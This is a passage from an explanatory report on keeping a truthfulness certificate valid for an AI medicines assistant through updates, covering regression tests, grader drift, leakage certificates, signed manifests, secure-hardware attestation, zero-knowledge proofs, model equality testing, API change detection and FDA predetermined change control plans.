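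Requiring an update to pass on every slice makes safe updates fail more often. If ten slices each have an 80% chance of passing and their results are independent, all ten pass only 11% of the time. Small slices also need wide margins. At the rate of changed marks in the example, a 200-question slice has an 80% chance of passing only if the margin is about 3.2 points. Holding each of ten slices to a 1-point margin would take about 20,000 questions in total.

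Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they updated small networks that read handwritten digits. They had 35 to 37 test examples per digit and a margin of 3 points. Every update failed, even in an experiment where average accuracy had improved, and their procedure kept the old model each time. For the medicines assistant, a sensible compromise is to define a few slices in advance, such as children, pregnancy and kidney disease, based on how much harm an error could do, and to collect extra questions for them. Even then, the suite can't protect a group that nobody defined.

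### Testing until something passes

A developer whose update fails the test can adjust it and try again. If each of ten unacceptable versions has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a developer with 100 slightly unacceptable versions obtained approval for a harmful one 97.5% of the time.

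They suggest several remedies. The developer can experiment freely on separate questions, then submit one frozen version for a single test. If it must submit several versions, the assessor can divide the permitted 5% error rate among them, which cut harmful approvals in the simulation to 3.0%. The assessor can also set the order of testing in advance and stop at the first failure. Under any of these rules, a repaired version counts as a new attempt and needs new questions. The assessor should record every attempt, because a pass on the first try is much stronger evidence than a pass on the twentieth.

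### Leaked questions

The developer may also train on reused questions, perhaps by accident if the questions have appeared online. This risk is especially high for public benchmarks such as SimpleQA Verified, so they are better used as templates for a test suite than as the suite itself.

The sealed part helps reveal this. If an update cuts the error rate from 3% to 1% on the open questions but leaves it at 3% on comparable sealed ones, the developer has probably trained on the open questions, and the assessor should ignore the apparent improvement. Sealed questions do not stay secret forever, because whoever hosts the model receives each question the assessor sends. The assessor therefore needs the host to agree not to keep or share the questions, and should replace some of them after every test. Replacing questions does not harm the comparison as long as the old version is still running,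 because both versions can answer the new ones.

### Graders that change

An AI model that grades the answers can also be updated. Suppose a grader caught 54 of the assistant's 60 false answers before its own update and 48 afterwards. The assistant would seem to have improved by 0.3 points even though it had not changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a way to distinguish a change in the grader from a change in the system under test. At regular intervals, the grader re-marks a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. Since those answers never change, a shift in their marks must come from the grader. In Li's experiments, this method detected an unannounced change of grader model in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test. When the grader's instructions became stricter, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, repeating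 an ordinary significance test on recent marks, raised alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

Newer graders are not always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three models as reviewers of research proposals. They distinguish three problems, each with its own remedy:

- The new grader is uniformly harsher or more lenient. The assessor can adjust its scores, as would mostly work for the Qwen model they tested, which became more lenient.
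- It ranks answers differently. No adjustment can repair this, so the new grader must mark the old answers again.
- It no longer distinguishes good from bad. The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it still wrote a specific explanation for each. The assessor should not use such a grader.

They estimate that about 200 test calls are enough to tell which problem has occurred. The Mistral version did not fail this way when reviewing code, so the test answers should come from the certified domain.

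The program that reads the grader's or model's output can matter just as much. Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from one model's replies to maths problems, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Style can also mislead a grader. Haas and colleagues found that their grader gave inconsistent marks to correct answers that added extra information, and to vague refusals. An update that made the medicines assistant wordier could therefore change its score even if its answers remained equally accurate.

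The simplest protection is to save the old version's answers and have one frozen grader mark them and the new version's answers in the same session, with the same instructions. A grader with public weights is safer because its developer cannot withdraw or alter the assessor's copy.

### What happens after the test

The assessor should agree the response to each result with the pharmacy before running the suite:

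| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The upper limit on the worsening is below the margin, overall and in every high-risk slice; refusals are steady and the sealed part agrees | The certificate continues, with a dated supplement naming the new version |
| The range for the worsening includes the margin | Keep the old version in service; test more questions or recertify |
| One slice fails and the others pass | Retest that slice; meanwhile, send its questions to a pharmacist |
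| The whole range is above the margin, or a new error could cause serious harm | Withdraw the update; suspend the certificate if customers already have it; repeat the full test after repairs |
| The questions have leaked or the grader is unreliable | No verdict; repair the suite and run it again |

In the worked example, the range runs from 0.1 to 1.4 points, so it includes the 1-point margin. If the true worsening is 0.75 points, showing that it is below 1 point would take about 32,000 questions, and pharmacists would have to mark at least 1,000 pairs of differing answers. Recertification may well be easier, because the new version gave 75 false answers, fewer than the 83 that the original test allowed. If its true error rate is 3.75%, it would pass a full test on 2,000 fresh questions about 84% of the time. The assessor should not issue a new certificate from the existing count if the developer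 has already used the suite to choose between updates.

A new certificate at the same 5% limit would be accurate, but customers could not tell from it that the assistant had probably got slightly worse. They could if it also printed both versions' measured error rates beside the limit. If the provider has already withdrawn the old version, the pharmacy cannot keep using it during the new test, so the pharmacy has to take the certificate down until the results arrive.

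## Certifying that an update changed only what was declared

A regression suite can show that an update did not make the medicines assistant worse on average, but not which answers the update changed. A pharmacy that asked for better advice on kidney disease might find that the advice on painkillers had also changed. In a preprint from November 2026, Usama and Qadir propose a certificate for this problem. Before training, the developer declares which questions the update should affect, and the assessor then tests whether the answers to all other questions stayed the same.

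### Why a limit on total disagreement is not enough

The disagreement rule can only approve updates that change few answers, but a useful update may have to change many. Suppose 10% of customers' questions concern kidney disease, and the update changes 30% of those answers, as the pharmacy wanted. The old and new versions then disagree on 3% of all questions, which exceeds the assistant's 1.3-point margin even if no other answer has changed.

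Write m for the declared region's share of all questions, λᵢₙ for the share of answers that change inside it, and λ for the leakage, which is the share that change outside it. Then

total disagreement = m · λᵢₙ + (1 − m) · λ

A limit on total change restricts the changes the pharmacy asked for as well as the ones it did not. Usama and Qadir limit only λ. Balachandran's DISCERN procedure can show whether such an update is worse, but not whether it changed only what it was meant to change.

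### Committing to the region before training

Usama and Qadir call the region a declared change envelope. The developer can define it with a rule (such as "every question that mentions kidney disease"), a written description that a fixed AI judge applies, or a score with a fixed cut-off. Before training starts, the developer publishes a hash of the definition so that nobody can alter it later without being detected.

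Without this step, the developer could train the model, see which answers had changed and then declare a region that contained them. Leakage would be zero whatever the update had done. Leakage is also zero if the region covers every question, so the certificate must also state what share of traffic the region covers. In the experiments, the training program itself logged the hash. A pharmacy would do better to have the assessor hold the hash, since a hash does not prove when someone computed it.

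### A test that needs no correct answers

The assessor runs both versions on recent questions from outside the region and counts the answers that differ. As with the disagreement rule, nobody has to mark the answers as right or wrong, because the assessor only checks whether they match. The new version can run on copies of live questions in the background while customers still receive the old version's answers.

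Ordinary confidence limits fail if the assessor keeps recalculating them, so Usama and Qadir use a running score. Suppose the tolerance is 2%. The score starts at 1 and measures how many times more likely the results are under a lower leakage rate, q, than under 2%. Each unchanged answer multiplies the score by (1 − q)/0.98, and each changed answer multiplies it by q/0.02. The assessor issues the certificate when the score reaches 20. If the true leakage is 2% or more, the chance of this ever happening is at most one in twenty, however often the assessor checks.

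With q at 1%, each changed answer halves the score, and about 68 unchanged answers restore it. Nobody knows the best q in advance, so the test averages the scores for ten values of q, with half the weight on zero. An update with no leakage then passes after 172 questions. No valid test could pass it much sooner, because an update with 2% leakage would still give 148 unchanged answers in a row slightly more than 5% of the time.

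This one-sided test works only for a tolerance fixed in advance. Usama and Qadir's main method instead calculates an upper limit on leakage that remains valid at every moment and for any tolerance. If no answer has changed after t questions, the limit falls to 2% once

(t + 1) · 0.98ᵗ ≤ 0.05

which happens at 451 questions. The factor t + 1 is the price of not knowing the leakage rate in advance. Both methods need many more questions when the update leaks a little. The table shows how many it takes to certify leakage of at most 2% with a 5% risk of error. All rows except the first are medians from simulations.

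| True leakage | Upper limit for any tolerance | One-sided test at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 451 | 172 |
| 0.5% | 910 | 385 |
| 1% | 2,340 | 1,070 |
| 1.5% | 10,350 | 5,310 |

As in a regression test, the questions must be fresh random draws from real traffic, and several candidates have to share the permitted 5%.

### How far ordinary updates leaked

Usama and Qadir measured leakage on nearly 12,000 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, counting an answer as changed if the model preferred a different option after the update. They updated two main models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the weights. The medical and legal updates each used 2,000 questions from their subject. The policy update taught the model a company rule to file science and technology news under business.

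| Update | Region's share of traffic | Leakage, Qwen | Leakage, Llama | Share of changes inside region, Qwen | Share of changes inside region, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 18.4% | 9.9% | 15.9% | 33.5% | 25.2% |
| Legal | 11.1% | 9.5% | 15.6% | 24.0% | 22.3% |
| Policy | 8.9% | 21.8% | 30.5% | 9.7% | 7.6% |

Across repeated runs, only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers fell inside the declared region. Running the unchanged models with different batches altered less than 1% of answers, so rounding explains few of the changes.

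An accuracy test would have missed most of the changes from the medical and legal updates. Qwen's medical update changed 9.9% of answers outside medicine, yet accuracy there rose by 1.1 points. Of all answers outside medicine, 7.7% switched between right and wrong, so about 4.4% became right and 3.3% became wrong, while the other 2.2% went from one wrong answer to another.

The policy update lowered accuracy outside its region by 10.5 points in Qwen and 11 in Llama. This was partly due to an accident in the training data. The news categories always appeared in the same order, with business as option C and science as option D, and the model learned to choose C over D on unrelated questions too. Shuffling the options removed the loss of accuracy, but leakage was still 7.9% in Qwen and 11.4% in Llama.

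The problem does not seem limited to these training runs. Ten published versions that other developers had fine-tuned from the same models, including one for medical reasoning and one for Russian, changed 6% to 14% of answers on the same questions, while net accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points.

To declare a more realistic region, a developer needs to predict which answers outside the current one will change. The description of an update's purpose predicted this hardly better than chance. For the medical and legal updates, how strongly the old model preferred its answer was a much better predictor. The updates changed more than half of the answers that the old model barely preferred, and at most 0.4% of those it preferred by a very large margin. A short trial run of the training also predicted the changes well in most cases. Even so, keeping leakage to 5% this way would have required declaring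 19% to 40% of all traffic.

### Anchoring the new model to the old one

The link between leakage and KL divergence across the 256 trained variants (a rank correlation of 0.94) suggests a remedy, which is to keep that divergence small on questions outside the region. Usama and Qadir prove that an answer can change only if

KL divergence ≥ g² / 2

where g is the gap between the old model's probabilities for its two best options. If the old model gave them 60% and 40%, for example, the divergence must be at least 0.02 nats. The share of questions that meet this condition is therefore an upper bound on leakage, and a far tighter one than the bound based on average divergence. A developer can calculate it before the assessor gets involved. Of the 99 variants for which it was below 10% on the developer's own questions, 93 turned out to leak less than 5%.

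Anchoring puts the remedy into the training itself. Alongside the new material, the developer gives the model ordinary questions from before the update, without correct answers, and penalises it for departing from the old model's probabilities:

training loss = loss on the new material + β · average KL divergence from the old model

A larger β holds the model closer to its old answers. At β = 1, leakage from the three updates fell to between 1.6% and 3.3% in Qwen and between 2.7% and 5.2% in Llama. At β = 10, the medical update leaked 1.4% in Qwen and 2.5% in Llama. None of the ordinary LoRA updates could be certified at even 5% leakage, but all six anchored updates could be with a suitable β, after 200 to 1,750 unmarked questions. The result also held for retrained copies on about 12,000 questions that Usama and Qadir had set aside until the end.

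Simpler remedies did worse on the policy update. Shrinking the update to a quarter of its size still left 4.4% to 7.5% leakage and lost about half of the intended change. Penalising divergence on the training questions also reduced the intended change, because the model is supposed to change on those questions.

Anchoring can reduce the intended gain when that gain is small. On 6,277 medical questions, ordinary training raised Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points, while anchored training raised it by 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring did not reduce Llama's gain, and the large policy change survived in both models. Anchoring also suppresses useful side effects, such as the 1.1-point gain outside medicine, because it pulls the model back towards all of its old answers, including the false ones.

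Anchoring works only if the anchor questions share the format of the traffic the developer wants to protect and training proceeds in small enough steps. The questions' subject matters less than their format. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, anchored updates leaked 1.6% to 2.9% at a low learning rate and 12% to 20% at a rate ten times higher. On Mistral-7B, no version could be certified reliably. On Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model, anchoring cut leakage from 7–15% to under 3%.

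*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) calculates a region of weights within which the model provably keeps a required level of performance on an earlier task, then moves any proposed update back inside that region. The difficulty is finding a region large enough to be useful, since one that contained only the original weights would be safe but would rule out every update.

### Drift over many updates

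Leakage adds up across updates, just as disagreement does. If ℓₜ is the share of all questions that update t changes outside its own declared region, then after T updates

drift outside all declared regions ≤ ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

At 5% leakage per update, the bound reaches 100% after about 20 updates. The protected area may also shrink, since the guarantee excludes questions in each newly declared region. If ten updates each declared a separate tenth of the traffic, the guarantee would no longer cover any of it.

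Usama and Qadir tested this by applying four updates in a row: medical, legal, policy and a set of edited facts.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Actual drift, ordinary training | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Actual drift, anchored training | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Certified limit for anchored training, adding up the updates | 12.0% | 17.6% |
| Certified limit for anchored training, comparing first and last models | 5.2% | 6.8% |

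Comparing the last model directly with the first gave a limit less than half as high, which is another reason for the assessor to keep the certified baseline running.

### Where the certificates stop working

The evidence comes from one pool of benchmark questions in one prompt format, and no independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared. Each update had a single purpose and used at most a few thousand examples, which is far less training than a new release of a commercial chatbot receives.

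Longer answers are harder to certify. When the models wrote out their answers to the multiple-choice questions, the main method still certified five of the six anchored updates at 5%, and the one-sided test certified all six. On short factual questions without options, updates anchored on multiple-choice questions changed the substance of 10% to 26% of answers, compared with about 5% from re-batching alone. Adding anchors in the free-text format reduced this to between 9% and 21%.

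No update could be certified for open-ended chat, even at 10% leakage. Anchored updates changed the substance of 23% to 40% of replies, and ordinary updates changed 40% to 51%. Re-batching alone changed 11% to 21%. An AI judge decided which replies had changed, and Usama and Qadir did not check its error rate against human readers. Calculation routines whose results don't depend on batch size would help. Comparing only the dose limits in the replies might also help, though nobody has tested whether anchoring keeps those limits stable.

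A low average can also hide large changes in the answers to one group of questions. One anchored update that taught Qwen 400 false facts had only 5.3% leakage overall, but it changed 89% of answers to questions that asked for the same kind of fact about other subjects. As with accuracy, high-risk groups such as children need a separate result.

### What low leakage adds to a truthfulness claim

Outside the declared region, a new false answer is either an old one that survived or a leaked change. Measured as shares of all questions, this gives

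false answers ≤ old false answers outside the region + leaked answers + false answers inside the region

The assessor can then keep the old result for most questions and retest only the region. Suppose 50 of the assistant's 60 false answers in the original test were outside the kidney region. The upper limit for such answers is about 3.2% of all questions. If a retest shows that at most 5% of the kidney answers are false, those false answers add at most 0.5%, because kidney questions make up a tenth of the traffic. That leaves 1.3% of all questions for leaked answers, which is about 1.4% of the questions outside the region, before any allowance for combining three estimates.

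The certificates in these experiments are too coarse for that. Most were for 5% leakage and the best for 2%, and re-batching alone can use up more than half of the 1.4%. But the bound is pessimistic, since it treats every leaked answer as newly false. Pharmacists could instead mark the leaked answers. At 1.6% leakage, that would be about 29 of the 1,800 questions outside the region, so low leakage would save them most of the marking, but not all of it.

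Low leakage is no evidence that the answers inside the region are true. Usama and Qadir used the editing method MEMIT to insert the same 400 false facts into Qwen. The edited model often gave the false answers when questions about those facts were reworded, but its leakage was only 2.4%, so it qualified for a certificate at 5%. The assessor therefore needs a separate accuracy test inside the region, such as the non-inferiority test that Zhang and colleagues use. Low leakage also does not protect against facts that change after the original test.

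## Proving that the running model is the certified one

The original test, the regression suite and the leakage certificate all apply to particular files. A customer's question goes to whatever model the host is running, and an unchanged model name does not show that the host is running those files. How firmly the pharmacy chain can establish that they match depends mostly on how much the host cooperates.

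### From file hashes to a signed manifest

The assessor can tie a certificate to exact files in five steps:

1. Compute the hash of each weight file. With SHA-256, a standard method, the result is 64 characters long however large the file is.
2. Do the same for everything else that shapes the answers: the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the system prompt, the decoding settings, the retrieval index, and any tools and filters.
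3. List every file name and its hash in one document, the manifest.
4. Sign the manifest with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.
5. Compute the hash of the manifest and print it on the certificate.

Changing any file changes its hash, which changes the manifest and the manifest's own hash. The pharmacy can compare the old and new manifests line by line to find which layer changed.

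Changing even one bit of a model file changes its hash. For example, flipping the last bit of a single weight stored in the 16-bit format BF16 can move it from 0.3125 to about 0.3145. This probably changes no answers, but the new hash is completely different. Saving the same weights in a different file format also changes the hash. A mismatch is therefore a reason to compare answers, not evidence that the assistant has become less accurate. A match doesn't guarantee identical answers either, because chips and batch sizes affect rounding.

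*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that checks signed claims about a model before a company lets it into its systems. Each claim contains the hash of the file it describes, so nobody can attach it to another file with the same name. The gate admits the model, blocks it or holds it for a person to examine. The claims can include test results, so a truthfulness certificate would fit this scheme. The gate relies on existing tools for signing software, such as Sigstore and in-toto. Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how well it works or how much delay it adds. They also warn that an intact file can still contain harmful behaviour that was there from the start.

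These checks require access to the model's files. If the pharmacy runs an open model on its own computers, its staff can recompute the hashes at any time. If it rents the model, a hash reported by the host doesn't prove which model is running, because the host could copy the hash from the certificate while running a different model.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can provide evidence of what a remote computer is running. They can set up an enclave, a shielded area with encrypted memory that is designed to keep out even the computer's owner. Attestation then works as follows:

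1. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it and updates a protected register: new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece). The final value depends on every piece and on their order.
2. The software in the enclave loads the weights and the system prompt, and hashes those as well.
3. The chip signs a report containing the register value, the other hashes and a random number from whoever requested the report. The random number prevents the host from sending an old report. The signing key never leaves the chip.
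4. The pharmacy checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the hashes with the manifest.

The register value identifies the software but does not show that the software correctly reports which model is running. Someone still has to read the code and confirm, for example, that it hashes the same weights it uses.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran the test itself inside an enclave. The developer uploads encrypted weights, the auditor uploads an encrypted set of questions and a marking program, and neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the program. Later, an enclave that serves customers compares its model's hash with the one in this record and stops if they differ. It can also sign each answer, so a customer could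 prove which audited model gave it.

Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, rounded to 4 bits, in Amazon's enclaves, which cannot use graphics chips. They compared it with an ordinary processor and with a graphics chip running the 16-bit version:

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
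| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the graphics chip. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but its table shows that as the ratio for the ordinary processor.) If the medicines assistant wrote 200 tokens for each of 2,000 questions, the enclave would take about 60 hours and cost about $23. That is acceptable for an occasional test, but customers would wait nearly two minutes for each answer. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with their own secure mode to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times. In 2025, however, a model had to fit on a single such chip.

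One proposal for larger models is to audit a 4-bit copy and serve the original, with a signed record that the copy was made from the original. This isn't enough for a truthfulness certificate, which would cover only the copy because the record doesn't prove that the two models give the same answers.

The prototype's marking program also returned a single score, which suits multiple-choice questions. Pharmacists must mark the medicines assistant's answers, so the enclave would have to release the signed answers to the assessor.

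Attestation depends on trusting the chip maker, and researchers have found flaws in several secure processors. The signed report identifies the firmware and software, so a checker can reject versions with known flaws. An assessor could also repeat the audit on chips from different makers, and the result would be credible if at least one of the chips was sound. But this weakens secrecy, because one compromised chip could expose the weights or the audit questions.

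### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer can prove facts about its model while keeping the weights secret. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which resembles a hash with a random number mixed in. The commitment reveals nothing about the weights, and the developer cannot later pretend that it stands for different ones. The developer then runs the assessor's test and proves that the committed weights produced the reported score. It could also attach a similar proof to every answer it sends a customer.

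The obstacle is the time these proofs take. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights. A later system, zkLLM, needs several minutes for a language model with 13 billion weights and produces a proof of about 200 kilobytes, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). That is rapid progress, but proving the medicines assistant's 2,000 answers at five minutes each would still take about a week. A method called TOPLOC needs less computation but is less rigorous. It uses compact fingerprints of the model's calculations, and it also needs the host's cooperation. Developers of open models have no weights to hide, so they can use simpler and faster proofs.

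Other proofs cover how a model was produced. A proof of fine-tuning aims to show that the new weights result from applying a stated training procedure to the old weights and a committed set of examples. This could confirm that a developer trained the medicines assistant only on the leaflets it had declared, but not what the assistant learned from them or which older facts it lost.

In *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, Shang and Chen (2026) prove a narrower claim, that the new weights differ from the old ones only within an agreed limit. The limit can apply to the overall size of the change, the number of weights changed, or the rank of the change, a measure of its complexity that is low for LoRA add-ons.

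To check the overall size of the change in the weights, the method gives each weight's change a random plus or minus sign and adds them up. If only two weights changed, by 3 and 4, the total is either 7 or 1 in size, depending on the signs. The root mean square of 7 and 1 is 5, which equals the overall size of the change, √(3² + 4²). The same holds for billions of weights, so a modest number of random totals can measure the change without revealing any single weight.

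The proof for a model with 7 billion weights took 8.2 minutes to produce on one graphics chip and 0.31 seconds to check. It was 3.8 megabytes, compared with more than a gigabyte for a general-purpose proof. Shang and Chen expect models with 70 billion weights or more to remain a challenge.

The size check may be looser than the paper claims. The paper reports that the check is nearly certain to reject any change more than 10% over the limit. But at the quoted confidence level, its formula rejects a change only if one of the random totals exceeds roughly eight times the limit, and a change 50% over the limit would rarely produce a total that large.

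Even a perfect proof of this kind would reveal little about truthfulness, and Shang and Chen state that their method does not certify behaviour. The LoRA updates that Usama and Qadir tested had low rank by design but still changed many answers outside the declared region. Even a limit of one altered weight would allow the change that made LLaMA2-13B produce nonsense. The proof is more useful for catching a developer who claims to have made a small update but has replaced much of the model.

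### Assumptions that fail in practice

A certificate can be worthless even when its proof is valid. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest developer could certify a model at over 99% accuracy on the auditor's data when it was less than 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography worked as designed, but it proved only the model's accuracy on the auditor's data, and readers of the certificate would have taken that as the model's accuracy in general.

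Three assumptions connect the two:

- The developer fixed the model before seeing any of the audit data.
- The auditor has not used the same data in an earlier audit from which the developer could learn it.
- A score on the audit data carries over to new data from the same source. Statistics can justify this, but only if the audit data are independent of the model and of its training data.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. The papers on three of those six did not describe the procedures fully enough for a firm verdict, but they suggested using public test data, which would break the first assumption. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal the problem. The experiments covered accuracy, fairness and privacy, not false statements by chatbots, but a truthfulness certificate relies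 on the same assumptions.

The remedy is for the developer to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh test data. The developer then runs the test and proves the score. Luck and colleagues prove that under this procedure a passing model has the certified property, apart from a small error that the auditor can calculate. For the medicines assistant, the developer could send the assessor the manifest's hash on Monday, and the assessor could draw the 2,000 questions from enquiries that arrive on Tuesday.

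Secure hardware does not remove this problem. The enclave in *Attestable Audits* hides the questions during the test, but the prototype used public benchmarks, which any developer could have seen beforehand.

### Comparing samples of answers

If the host offers neither attestation nor proofs, the pharmacy can still compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Since even an unchanged model's answers vary, Gao and colleagues test whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Let S be the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. With A for the trusted copy's answers and B for the service's, the test measures

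difference = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 · S(A, B)

Suppose every answer from A is "eight tablets daily" and every answer from B is "six tablets daily", with each word counting as one token. Two answers from the same source match in three positions, and two from different sources match in two. The difference is 3 + 3 − (2 × 2) = 2. If both sources always gave the same answer, it would be zero. The tester checks whether a difference could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two groups and counting how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much.

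With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from both sources, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a changed model. The changes included rounding the weights to fewer bits and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-made. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It usually detected fine-tuning, even when the training data were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

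In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's open Llama models. It flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had published, and each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All of Together AI's services passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company.

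A flagged service is not necessarily less truthful. On a programming test, larger differences between services correlated only moderately with larger gaps in accuracy. The statistic doesn't measure which dose is right, so it would be just as large if the trusted copy had given the wrong one.

A pass is also weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. The test flagged one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on both mathematics and science questions. The paper cautions that a pass does not certify that a service runs the right model, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

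The test also needs a trustworthy reference for comparison. For an open model, the assessor can run the published weights. For a closed model, the best available reference is a set of answers saved from the same service on the day of certification.

### Tracking probabilities and near-ties

Hundreds of answers per check are too many for constant monitoring. Some services return the probabilities behind each token, which contain far more information than the token itself. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and compare the average log probabilities of the most likely tokens at two times. With ten replies from each version, the test could usually detect a single step of fine-tuning, although LoRA updates were harder to detect. One such request an hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

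The researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers over more than four months, though most services were monitored for only part of that time. They found 37 suspected changes, all but three of them to open models. That is 0.86 per service per year, so a 12-month certificate on one of these services would face nearly one suspected change, on average, before it expired. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

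In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model without needing its token probabilities. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned those probabilities. Their method searches for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, such a prompt sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one of them appears.

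Finding suitable prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests for most services, and recording their normal behaviour took 50 more per prompt. After that, each check needed 15 one-token replies, three for each of five prompts. Over 23 days of daily checks, 8 of 53 services showed a lasting change. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. The search found no near-ties at about a fifth of the services tried, and the method cannot work where a reasoning model hides the start of its output.

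Both methods detect changes in a service but do not test its truthfulness. They react to changes in rounding or serving software that may have no effect on accuracy, and they do not identify the cause. They can also miss a change that appears only later in an answer, such as a limit on length. They measure change from the first day of monitoring, so they show that a service has changed from the certified model only if monitoring began when the assessor tested that model.

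### Fingerprints

Fingerprinting is meant to identify which model is answering. LLMmap, the method that *Real Money, Fake Models* used alongside the equality test, sends a set of handwritten queries and uses a classifier to find the known model whose replies are most similar. Its designers chose queries that give stable results when a model changes slightly, so that a fine-tuned Llama is still identified as Llama.

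Fingerprinting suits a buyer who suspects that a cheap service has substituted an entirely different model. It works poorly for a certificate because a new system prompt or a 4-bit version could push the assistant over its 5% limit without changing the fingerprint. The classifier may also misidentify a model missing from its list by choosing the closest match.

Other fingerprints are designed to detect small changes to the model. ESF, for example, uses queries whose outputs are highly sensitive to such changes, but choosing these queries requires access to the original weights. An assessor who had that access during certification could choose them then and keep them secret.

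### What each method covers

| Method | What a pass establishes | Whom the pharmacy must trust | System prompt | Live web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | These files are the certified ones | The signer, and whoever runs the files | Yes, if listed | No; only saved pages |
| Attestation | The listed software and files are running in the enclave | The chip maker, and whoever reviewed the software | Yes, if the enclave hashes it | The search program, but not the pages it finds |
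| Zero-knowledge proof of a score or answer | The committed weights produced it | The cryptography and, for a score, the independence of the test data | Yes, if the proof includes it | Only if the proof includes the retrieved text |
| Proof of bounded weight change | The weights moved no further than agreed | The cryptography, and whoever committed to the old weights | No | No |
| Model equality testing | The test found no difference on the sampled prompts | The source of the reference answers, and the host not to treat test prompts specially | Yes, if the prompts go through the whole assistant | Poorly, because changing pages also change the answers |
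| Tracking probabilities or near-ties | The test found no change at the start of the replies | The host not to treat test prompts specially | Yes, if the prompts go through the whole assistant | No |
| Fingerprint | The replies resemble those of a known model | The maker of the classifier, and the host not to treat test prompts specially | Mostly no | No |

The pharmacy's choice depends on where the model runs. If the model runs on the pharmacy's own computers, the pharmacy can recompute the manifest every time the assistant starts. If a host offers secure hardware, the pharmacy can request a signed report at the start of each connection and refuse to send questions if the hashes differ. With any other host, it has to rely on alarms. An hourly check costs almost nothing, and if a change lasts, the pharmacy can run an equality test and then the regression suite, which is the only one of these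 checks that measures false answers.

Live web search remains a gap even with secure hardware, because signing the assistant's files cannot keep other people's websites from changing. An attested search program could save a copy of every page it retrieves, along with the page's hash. If a customer later complained about a wrong dose, the pharmacy could check whether the assistant misread the page or the page itself was wrong.

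## Medical device change plans and their use for truthfulness claims

A changed hash shows the pharmacy chain that part of the assistant is different, but not whether the assessor would have accepted the difference. For expected changes, such as revised leaflets, the assessor could decide in advance whether to accept them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. Along with its device, a maker submits a plan that lists the changes it intends to make and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no further approval.

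### Why the FDA approves some changes in advance

Most AI devices need the FDA's permission before they go on sale in the US. The maker needs permission again for a major change in the device's purpose or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for makers who could retrain their software every few months. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, and makers generally lock the models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring such devices.

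The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says that the FDA suggested change plans in 2019 to help with this problem and that Congress authorised them in 2022. The law, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, isn't limited to AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, finalised in December 2024, explains how to write a plan for an AI device. The version reissued in August 2025 recommends the same three parts. The guidance is only advice, so a maker can take another approach that satisfies the law.

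### What a plan contains

The three parts are:

- Description of modifications: what the maker will change and how the device should perform afterwards. It also states how often updates will come, whether software will install them automatically and whether every hospital will get the same one.
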